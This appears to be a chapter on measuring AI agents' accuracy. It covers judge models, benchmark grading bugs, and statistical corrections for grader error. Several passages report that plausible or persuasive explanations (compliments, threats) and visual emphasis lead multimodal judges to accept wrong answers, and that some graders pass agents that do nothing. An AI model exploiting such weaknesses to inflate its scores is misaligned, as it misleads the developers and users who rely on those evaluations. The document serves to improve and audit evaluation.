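Agents usually submit a chart or an answer with some accompanying text, which can influence the judge's verdict. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called JUPE to measure this effect by changing only the explanation while keeping the image, question and answer the same. The questions concern medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there.

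In the main set, GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, 84 of them correctly and 96 wrongly. Fourteen judges assessed these answers under several conditions:

- no explanation
- a plain explanation that a model wrote afterwards to justify the answer
- the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini produced with the answer
- an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as compliments or threats
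- two controls: vague text that would fit any image, and reasoning taken from a different question.

The judges had the image but no reference answer. They chose one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and Cai and colleagues counted the lower two as rejections.

An explanation could make a judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or simply more willing to accept both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, separates these effects. Let W be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. Then:

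discriminability d′ = z(W) − z(R)

criterion c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A lower c means it accepts answers more readily, whether or not they are right. The results for the judge Gemma 3-27B show why both measures are needed.

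| Gemma 3-27B | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 96 | 39 | 29 |
| Right answers rejected, of 84 | 28 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| d′ | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| c | −0.33 | −0.72 |

With an explanation, this judge passed 13 more right answers but also 10 more wrong ones. Its overall accuracy rose, so anyone who looked only at that figure would conclude that the explanations had helped.

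The average over all 14 judges shows a similar pattern. Plain explanations cut the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, from 42.4% to 29.7%, and step-by-step reasoning cut it by 13.8 points. Persuasive arguments had no more effect than plain explanations. Rejection of right answers also fell by 11 to 12 points, so overall accuracy dropped by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. The judges became clearly more willing to accept answers (the criterion shifted by −0.39 to −0.45), but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) did not clearly change.

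The effect on a published success rate would be much larger than you would expect from the change in accuracy. In the main set, 47% of the answers were right, but based on the averages above, the judges' scores would give a success rate of about 67% without explanations and 78% with plain explanations.

The controls suggest that judges respond to an explanation's content. Vague text made them slightly stricter, and reasoning from another question made them much stricter. Among wrong answers that a judge had first labelled "definitely incorrect", 36% to 39% passed with a plausible explanation added, compared with 10% with vague text added.

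Two judges were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without a supporting explanation and 63.5% to 67.7% with one, and the explanation's content made little difference. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, and it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Luna was misled like the others on a second dataset, about objects in photographs, so its resistance may depend on the questions. Rejection rates fell by 4 to 13 points for the other four commercial models and by about 20 on average for the eight open models.

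These numbers probably overstate the problem for a strong judge on an easy task. The commercial models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and the wrong answers came from questions that GPT-5.4 mini had got wrong. Cai and colleagues also had a model write deliberately wrong answers to 70 easier questions. The judges rejected 84% of these without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive argument. The argument's effect was smaller on these questions but still present, even though the judges could answer 93% of them themselves.

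Explanations usually raised the judges' ratings of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the increase was 0.20 to 0.23 when the answer and explanation formed a single text. The larger increase is more worrying for agents because their reports usually have that form. Similarly, a memo that confidently describes its own chart could raise the chart's grade. Visual emphasis can also mislead judges. On the photograph questions, they rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain one, and 50.3% when the picture also had a red box around the object that the answer named.

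Hiding the explanation would reduce false passes, but it would increase false fails by nearly as much, because the judge would be no better at recognising a right answer. Warnings in the prompt have unpredictable effects. When judges were shown persuasive arguments, an instruction to be conservative raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B. A developer would have to test any such instruction on the specific judge being used.

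### Close agreement on charts

The best evidence for multimodal judges comes from chart tasks. *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges with people on 210 of its 260 tasks, in which agents create, repair or update charts and dashboards. Those 210 tasks have more than 3,000 rubric items. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people at a weighted kappa of 0.82, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. People agreed with each other at 0.90. The weakest judge, GPT-4o, still reached 0.78.

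Experts spent about six hours on each rubric. One task asks for a bubble chart of medical expenses by age and smoking status, and its rubric has 20 items worth one point each. One item requires the bubble for smokers aged 18 to 29 to show an average age of 22.34, average expenses of $27,518.04 and a count of 86. Others check whether the chart has a legend and whether the axes have titles. The judge receives the data behind the chart as well as the picture, so it doesn't have to estimate values from the size of a bubble. Specialists also examined outputs from five models and adjusted the rubrics to cover other valid solutions.

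This result isn't directly comparable with the pi of 0.41 in Patel and colleagues' study. In DV-World, the people and the judge scored the same rubric items, which left them much less room to disagree about what counts as correct, and many of the items are easy to check. The kappa shows that a judge can apply a detailed rubric nearly as consistently as a person, but not that someone without the rubric would agree with the total score.

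Meng and colleagues also checked whether the judges ranked five agents in the same order as people did. Four of the judges matched the human order exactly. GPT-4o swapped two agents whose scores from the main judge differed by only 0.3 points. Most of the order was easy to get right, though, because the agents' scores ranged from 13 to 44.

### Where experts disagree too

Much professional work can't be graded against a list of correct values. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as reports, slides, spreadsheets and audio. An expert in the occupation compares a model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and either prefers one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average, so OpenAI, which developed the benchmark, also trained a model to make these comparisons.

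The automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two experts. The formula behind these percentages gives credit for near misses:

agreement = 1 − |expert's score − grader's score|

The score is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50% agreement without reading anything. Measured from that 50% baseline, the automated grader got about three quarters of the way to the experts' level (65.7% against 70.8%, before rounding). But the experts' own level is low, which limits what any grader can achieve on this measure.

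The grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts about the work of OpenAI's more capable models, where accuracy matters most. The average doesn't show this. Patwardhan and colleagues connect the lower agreement with evidence that models tend to favour their own outputs, though better work is also harder to tell apart from a professional's. They marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable, for reasons including the grader's lack of internet access, missing fonts and trouble with sounds other than speech. They recommend experts as the main method and treat the grader as a cheaper approximation.

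Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) decided against automated grading for *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Human graders compare the agent's files with the freelancer's original work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The team had tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that a design could meet the listed requirements and still fall below a professional standard.

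The graders agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for the experts on GDPval, but that agreement doesn't show that they could recognise a successful project. The best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects, and two graders who each passed 2.5% of its projects at random would agree 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The graders may have agreed so often only because nearly all the work was bad enough for anyone to reject.

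Both accounts date from October 2025. The models available as judges have improved a great deal since, so the 66% is better treated as one early grader's result than as a limit on automated graders. Agents that succeed more often would also test the human graders better, because the graders would have to tell good work from nearly good work.

### What brings judges closer to people

These studies use different tasks, judges and measures of agreement, so comparing them can't show exactly why one judge did better than another. Three differences between them still seem important.

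Specific criteria require less subjective judgment. EnterpriseClawBench's visual judge had to rate qualities such as usefulness and depth, while DV-World's had to decide whether a legend was present. But a set of narrow questions can miss something a client would notice at once, as Mazeika and colleagues found. A developer can check for this by having some people grade with the rubric and others without it. The judge probably needs work if it disagrees with the people using the rubric, and the rubric probably needs work if the judge agrees with them but not with the others.

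Complete inputs let the judge check a claim instead of trusting it. DV-World's judge had the numbers behind each chart, while EnterpriseClawBench's visual judge saw the files only as pictures. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges, discriminability fell in 40 of 44 comparisons, so the judges were using the images, even though the explanations also influenced them.

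A reference helps a judge when it determines whether an answer is correct. DV-World's rubrics contain the correct values, so the judge only has to compare the output with them. JUPE's judges had to work out the answer themselves, and could accept a plausible explanation instead of doing so. GDPval's grader could compare the output with a professional's deliverable, but still agreed with experts only 66% of the time. A good example doesn't show how to weigh a clearer layout against a missing detail, and experts disagree about that too.

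For the chart in the sales memo, the judge could receive the correct monthly totals and an enlarged copy of the chart, then answer one question per month about whether the bar matches the total. It doesn't need to see the agent's description of the chart for that. It can then answer a separate question about whether the description matches the chart. A person should decide, at least for a sample of runs, whether the memo as a whole is good enough to send to a board, since that decision is closer to those in GDPval.

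## Computing an accuracy rate from verdicts

An accuracy rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks or runs. Whoever computes it must decide what to do with runs that crashed or never reached the grader, and leaderboards seldom publish that decision. The rate also varies when the evaluation is repeated, and it includes the grader's errors, which a developer can partly correct.

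### Choosing the denominator

Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks once each. The grader passes 30 runs and fails 12. Of the other eight, three stopped when the benchmark's server crashed, two ran out of time, two ended without triggering the grader, and one was on a task whose reference answer was wrong. The 30 passes can produce five different accuracy rates, depending on how these eight runs are counted.

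| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every run without a pass as a failure | 30 / 50 | 60.0% |
| Leave out the crashes | 30 / 47 | 63.8% |
| Also leave out the broken task | 30 / 46 | 65.2% |
| Also leave out the ungraded runs | 30 / 44 | 68.2% |
| Also leave out the timeouts | 30 / 42 | 71.4% |

How to score a run that didn't finish depends on why it stopped. A timeout should normally count as a failure if every agent had the same limit, because a user would have got no result either. A server crash is not evidence about the agent, so the developer should run the task again. Excluding crashed runs is less reliable, because long runs have more time to crash and are often on the harder tasks. When Sediqin and colleagues repeat runs, they exclude infrastructure failures, which they recognise by signs such as exhausted credit, a dead sandbox or no tool calls. The last sign is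 doubtful, because an agent that gives up immediately also makes no tool calls.

Readers usually can't tell which rule a benchmark follows. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined the code of 50 widely used repositories for testing and training models and found that none reports the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score. Most drop such runs without showing a count, and others count them as ordinary failures. In VisualWebArena, a web benchmark, an unreadable reply from the judge removes the whole task from the results.

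The rule can also change a comparison between agents. Masters and colleagues looked at two scaffolds that ran the same GPT-4o model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if a missing patch counts as a failure, and by 13.3 if those tasks are excluded. Counting missing patches as failures seems fairer here, because a developer who asked for a fix would have received nothing.

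Broken tasks can have a much larger effect. According to the *τ-bench (airline, original)* page of Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults. A separate page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers only the other 26. An agent that passed 25 of the original tasks could score anywhere from 4% (1 of 26) to 96% (25 of 26) on the clean set, depending on which it passed. A developer should remove the same broken tasks for every agent, and should choose them by examining the tasks themselves, because removing those that a favoured agent failed would raise its score.

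The accuracy rate also depends on whether the developer averages over runs or over tasks. If an agent passes all 8 runs of one task and fails both runs of another, its accuracy is 80% averaged over runs but 50% averaged over tasks. The two averages are equal when every task has the same number of runs. Otherwise, averaging over tasks is usually better, because averaging over runs gives a task extra weight just for being easy to repeat. A company that knows how often each kind of request comes up can use those frequencies as weights instead.

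### HAL's ungraded airline runs

HAL runs the same models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which is specific to the benchmark, and Generalist, which can attempt any kind of task. In HAL's published results, Generalist scores 13 points lower than Tool-Calling on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Liu (not the Liu who worked with Masters) found in 2026 that this gap came from the grading, so it is not evidence that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised work.

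τ-bench's grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that closes the case, such as a transfer to a human employee, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist sends a closing message and exits. If it hasn't transferred the customer, the stop signal usually never comes, the grader doesn't run, and the software stores a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's.

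Liu replayed the actions from the ungraded runs, without rerunning any agent, and applied the benchmark's own rule to the result. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, leaving it tied with Tool-Calling instead of 13 points behind. Both Generalist figures include one model that HAL never ran in Tool-Calling. For the nine models that ran in both scaffolds, Liu's table implies a rise from about 0.28 to 0.42, compared with 0.41 for Tool-Calling.

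Excluding the ungraded runs would have been a poor fix, because the runs that reached the grader were more successful than the rest. If the 51% also holds for these 41 tasks, excluding them would have given Generalist a score of about 0.59 (0.30 / 0.51), well above the 0.43 that Liu found by grading them.

Most of the increase came from tasks that only require reading the database, which any agent passes if it changes nothing. Tasks that require a change are better evidence that the agent did the work. On those, Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and in each of the 23 newly passed runs the agent had made the required change. After the re-grade, the scaffolds perform about equally under τ-bench's rule, but that rule is a weak test of whether the agent helped the customer.

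The results for single models are less certain because each is based on only 40 to 82 Generalist runs. Generalist scored lower than the other scaffold for eight of the nine models before the correction and for seven afterwards. The correction reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among all 27 stored sets of runs from the two scaffolds.

Liu recommends publishing every accuracy rate with the graded fraction, which is the share of runs on which the grader ran. A reader who sees "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" knows that grading the rest could put the accuracy anywhere from 0.30 to 0.79.

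### Other errors in the HAL records

When τ-bench's grader replays the reference actions, the environment adds them to the list of the agent's actions. HAL stored the combined list as the agent's record. Liu found grader actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record shows the complete reference solution.

Anyone who grades these records again, or trains a model on them, may credit the agent with the grader's work. Replaying the stored actions reproduced the original score in only 70% of the records with at least two substantive reference actions, and removing the grader's actions raised this to 92%. Deleting the grader's actions only from the end of each record isn't enough, because HAL sometimes added the agent's closing message after the grader had run. Liu's earlier audit missed 73 graded runs for this reason. Logs should record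 who took each action.

HAL's reported costs were also wrong for many runs because the software counted some model calls twice. This exactly doubled the total in 70 of 134 runs, while 46 runs had the right total. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because the error affected only some agents, it distorts any comparison of accuracy with cost.

Liu reported the three HAL problems on 3 September 2026. The maintainers reproduced all of them and added notes to the leaderboard, dated 5 October. In the notes, they describe Generalist's scores as a lower bound, warn that some of the listed costs are too high, and tell users to remove the reference actions from the records. They responded quickly and openly, but as of 3 November they hadn't changed the scores, costs or stored records. Someone who downloaded the data earlier might never see the notes.

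### Re-grading old runs with a new grader

Re-grading stored runs with a corrected grader saves money, but it produces a new measurement and can introduce new errors. Liu re-graded public runs from τ²-bench with several versions of its grader.

| Tasks | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, release 1.0.1 | the grading code | 4 of 136 pairwise rankings reversed; Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth to a tie for fifth |
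| Airline, release 1.0.0 | the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, in both directions; scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points |
| Telecom, release 1.0.1 | an error in rebuilding the environment | four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking change was a real correction, and τ²-bench's developers had announced that old and new scores weren't comparable. They listed the airline changes without such a warning. The telecom drop was caused by a fault in the command, which failed to recognise the type of agent in four stored files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every call to those tools then failed, but the command printed warnings and still produced a score, which for one agent fell from 0.99 to 0.17.

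Liu reported these problems as well, but τ²-bench's maintainers hadn't replied by 3 November, and a volunteer's repair for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval. Results for release 2.0.0 are, however, on a separate page from the older ones. Liu suggests that anyone re-grading logs name the version of the grader and the task data, publish every changed verdict, and have the process stop with an error when too many replayed calls return something different from the original.

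Changing the grading rule can affect scores as much as a new version does. Masters and colleagues applied two kinds of grader to the same τ-bench runs, one comparing databases and the other comparing tool calls. The choice of grader changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions, the same submissions passed 34.2% of the time if they had to beat the median competitor, and 13.3% if they had to win gold. Changing the rule moved scores by 1 point or less on two benchmarks of short answers and single programs. An accuracy rate for agents therefore needs a fuller description of its grader than a rate for a simple test.

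### Success in at least one run, or in all of them

When an agent attempts each task several times, the average success rate hides how consistent it is. Two other measures show this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give estimators for both. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs of a task, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then for that task:

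pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 5 runs of a task, and k is 2. The five runs form 10 possible pairs. One pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

A common shortcut is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, which here would give 0.6² = 0.36 instead of 0.3. On average this makes pass^k too high, because it can count the same successful run more than once. Applying the shortcut to the benchmark's overall rate is worse, because it ignores differences between tasks. If an agent averages 50%, the shortcut gives a pass^2 of 25%, which is correct only if the agent has an even chance on every task. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^2 of 50%.

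Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the benchmark's 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. Two of the combinations show how much the measures can differ.

| Agent | Average success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
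| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Pass@k suits tasks where someone can recognise the successful attempt, for example by running tests on five proposed patches, while pass^k suits customer service, where the agent gets one chance with each customer and has to be right every time.

Pass@k and pass^k both amplify the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed runs, independently each time, an agent that can't do a task still has a pass@5 of 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). If the grader wrongly fails 10% of successful runs, a perfect agent has a pass^5 of 59% (0.9⁵).

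### Variation between single runs

The same agent can get noticeably different scores on the same benchmark. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs through all 500 tasks ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of 2 or 3 points measured in a single run could therefore be luck.

Setting the temperature to 0 should in principle make a model produce the same output every time, but small differences in how computers round and batch their calculations can still change it. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. After "Let me search", it looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. After "Let me check", it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

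Scores on smaller benchmarks vary more between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* ran the same 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of tool use, 23 times with the same configuration. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of this variation came from the grader, because a model rewrote the grader's list of key points each time.

Grading the same stored runs several times shows how much the scores vary because of the grader alone. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use images and tools, graded two agents' runs three times and found standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Repeating the agents' runs as well gave 1.21 and 0.70. The second agent's scores appear to vary less when both the runs and the grading are repeated than when only the grading is, which shows how rough an estimate from three repeats is. Still, the grader's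 contribution doesn't look negligible.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to detect a real improvement. Their figures match the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation between runs:

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers are for determining which agent is better on those 500 tasks. More runs can't determine whether it would also be better on other tasks of the same kind.

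### How precise a single score is

A benchmark's tasks are usually a sample of the work that people care about, so a score needs an interval even if the agent behaves identically every time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a success rate. For an observed rate p on n independent tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 30 successes in 50 tasks, the Wilson interval is 46% to 72%. The simpler formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a similar interval, 46% to 74%, but it is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. For 50 successes in 50 tasks, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval is 93% to 100%.

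HAL's older *TAU-bench Airline* page lists 26 results, each from a single run of 50 tasks. The best score is 56%, with a Wilson interval of 42% to 69%. The next twelve scores all fall inside that interval.

Repeated runs of one task can't be treated as extra tasks. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks ten times each, always passing three and always failing the other two. Counting this as 30 passes on 50 tasks gives a Wilson interval of 46% to 72%, which is far too narrow because the evidence covers only five tasks. The Wilson interval for 3 of 5 is 23% to 88%.

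Real agents fall between this extreme and full independence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. For n tasks with K runs each,

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.1 points from a single run. Its score varied between runs by 1.5 points, which accounts for about half of the variance (1.5² out of 2.1²). Ten runs per task would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points, and no number of runs could bring it below about 1.5. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) therefore recommends a pilot with two or three runs per task, then spending the rest of the budget on more tasks. It also recommends calculating intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together.

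Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark implementations, reports 58.0% for GPT-5 on τ²-bench's airline tasks from one attempt per task, with a standard error of 7.1 points. The official leaderboard's 62.5% comes from four attempts per task, and treating all 200 attempts as independent would give a standard error of 3.4 points. The correct standard error could be anywhere from 3.4 to 6.8 points, depending on how consistent GPT-5 is on each task. Even at the low end of that range, the 4.5-point gap between the two scores could be due to chance.

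Different tasks can also be related. Miller found that accounting for questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. Agent tasks that share a mailbox or a codebase may be related in the same way. An interval also covers only measured variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that most published intervals leave out the effect of rewording the prompt.

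### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Two agents that attempt the same tasks tend to find the same ones hard. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference between them on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tasks and agent B passes 21:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 20 | 10 |
| A fails | 1 | 19 |

Agent A leads agent B by 18 points. If we ignore the pairing, the 95% interval for the lead is −1 to 37 points, so B could be just as good. But the two agents' verdicts differ on only 11 tasks, and A passes ten of them. The paired calculation takes this into account and gives an interval of 6 to 30 points, which is reasonable evidence that A is better. Readers can do the paired calculation only if the benchmark publishes the verdict for each task.

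Leaderboards compare many agents at once, which makes false winners more likely. Six agents make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% significance level would still produce an average of 0.75 false winners. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons.

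### Correcting a rate with recall and specificity

None of these intervals allow for wrong verdicts. A developer who knows how often the grader is wrong can correct the rate without correcting each verdict. One method comes from medical screening and has the name Rogan–Gladen, after the researchers who published it in 1978. The grader passes a share of the real successes equal to its recall, and a share of the real failures equal to 1 − specificity. If θ is the true success rate,

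observed rate = θ × recall + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Take a grader with a recall of 0.56, about what Lù and colleagues measured for rule-based web graders, and an assumed specificity of 0.95. If it passes 20% of runs, the true rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.56 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.51, or about 29%. This grader also multiplies the true difference between agents by the denominator, 0.51, so two agents that are really 10 points apart appear to be about 5 apart.

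The correction adds uncertainty, because recall and specificity are themselves estimates from runs that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance for n automatically graded runs, m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, where p is the observed rate, r the recall and s the specificity:

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

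Suppose the 20% comes from 500 tasks, and people labelled 50 successes and 100 failures to measure the grader. The uncorrected interval is about 16% to 24%, which is narrow but misses the estimated true rate. The corrected interval is about 17% to 41%. (Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval when there are few labels.)

With a grader this weak, hand labelling alone would work better. If the 150 labelled runs were a random sample from the benchmark, the share of successes among them would give an interval of about 22% to 37%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for when the correction beats hand labelling with the same number of labels. It implies that if recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even if automatic verdicts are free and unlimited. The correction is more attractive when someone has already measured the grader on earlier runs,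 because it then needs no new labels.

### Correcting a rate by checking passes and fails

The other method is to hand-check a random sample of the grader's passes and a random sample of its fails. Suppose a grader passes 160 of 400 runs and fails 240, for a rate of 40%. People check 50 of each and find that 3 of the passes and 8 of the fails are wrong. The estimated number of real successes is

160 × 47/50 + 240 × 8/50 = 150.4 + 38.4 = 188.8

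and 188.8 out of 400 is about 47%. The fails contribute more errors than the passes here, so checking only the passes would have lowered the rate to 38% and made it less accurate.

With so few checks, the 95% interval for these 400 runs is about 41% to 54%. If each run is on a different task and the tasks are a sample from a larger set, the interval for the larger set is about 40% to 55%. Labelling a random sample of 100 runs without using the grader's verdicts would give roughly 37% to 57%, so the verdicts do narrow the interval here. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the runs the grader failed, so most further checks should be of those runs. The section on auditing explains how to draw and label such samples.

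This method assumes that the checked runs are a random sample of the runs being scored. Reusing the error shares for another agent or a harder benchmark can give a badly wrong estimate. The grader in the first section had a recall of 90% and a specificity of 85%. On a benchmark with a true success rate of 40%, 80% of its passes and 7% of its fails were real successes. If the true rate were 5%, it would pass about 19% of runs. Applying the old shares would adjust this to 21%, while the formula with recall and specificity would give the true 5%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where only the success rate changed.

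### When the correction fails

A judge's recall and specificity can also differ between agents. If confident language makes the judge pass more failed runs, its specificity will be lower for agents that write confidently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when researchers measure a judge on one model's answers and apply the correction to another's.

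Fiedler used biology questions with known answers, on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was far worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its recall + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
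|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Recall and specificity, shared between models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Recall and specificity, separate for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse and gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. Measuring the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence. But dividing by a number close to 0 magnifies small errors in the labels, so the interval was too wide to be useful.

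PPI++, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference, is less sensitive to a bad judge. It starts with the success rate in a hand-labelled sample of the model's own answers and adjusts it by how the judge's pass rate differs between that sample and the full set:

estimate = success rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all runs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The weight λ approaches 0 as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. In this test, the estimated difference had the correct sign, but its interval did not include the true difference of 4.8 points.

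Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's recall and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when their sum is low or differs between models. An impossible result is also a warning sign. If the grader with a specificity of 0.95 passed only 3% of runs, the formula would give a true rate of −4%. Either the grader produced unusually few false passes by chance, or the specificity is wrong for these runs.

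Even a successful correction changes only the overall rate and leaves the individual verdicts as they were. The grader's errors therefore still affect pass^k, task-by-task comparisons of agents and any model trained on the passing runs.

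## Auditing a grader before and after use

Developers can find many of a grader's faults before any agent attempts the benchmark by grading runs whose correct verdict they already know. Other faults show up only in real runs, and someone has to read the logs to find them. The steps below are listed roughly in order of effort, starting with the least.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
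| **Before release** | | |
| 1. Grade the reference solution | impossible tasks, broken environments | a wrong reference, a grader that passes everything |
| 2. Grade an empty run | passes for doing nothing | passes for doing very little |
| 3. Grade a valid alternative | checks that are too narrow | solutions nobody thought of |
| 4. Grade damaged copies | missing or weak checks | kinds of damage nobody tried |
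| 5. Compare verdicts with blind human labels, on passes and fails | errors in real runs, and their frequency | rare errors, mistakes the labellers share |
| **After use** | | |
| 6. Re-grade stored logs | ungraded runs, effects of a new grader version | errors that both versions make |
| 7. Read the logs behind surprising verdicts | causes of errors, cheating | errors in verdicts that look normal |
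| 8. Publish the findings | faults that outsiders can recognise | anything the published logs leave out |

### Grading runs with a known verdict

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) applied the first four steps to the graders of published benchmarks. For τ²-bench, it made the test runs by altering each task's reference actions. Leaving out one action or changing one value to a neighbouring one produced a near-miss that should fail, while adding a harmless lookup produced a valid alternative that should pass.

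The grader gave the right verdict every time on 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks. On another 33, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught only 53% of the near-misses on average. On the other 24, an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison, as it did on the original τ-bench, and 23 of those tasks had no other check.

The grader rejected no valid alternatives, but the alternatives tested only added a lookup, which is about the mildest change possible. In Im's study, the same benchmark's grader failed 9 of 55 runs that people considered fully correct. A solution by someone who hasn't seen the reference is a much better test.

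*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering software, reports the counts from such a check. The expected verdict on each test file was set before the grader ran, and a second person reviewed these verdicts. After repairs, the grader accepted all 96 reference solutions in the sample and 85 valid alternatives. It also rejected every defective submission, but these were easy cases because each was either empty or a report that quoted results without the files behind them.

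The reference solution is a weak test of a grader when the same program produced the reference answers, because the check then compares the program with itself. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 grader defects. In one example, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, because the reference program had applied a scale factor that was not in the task.

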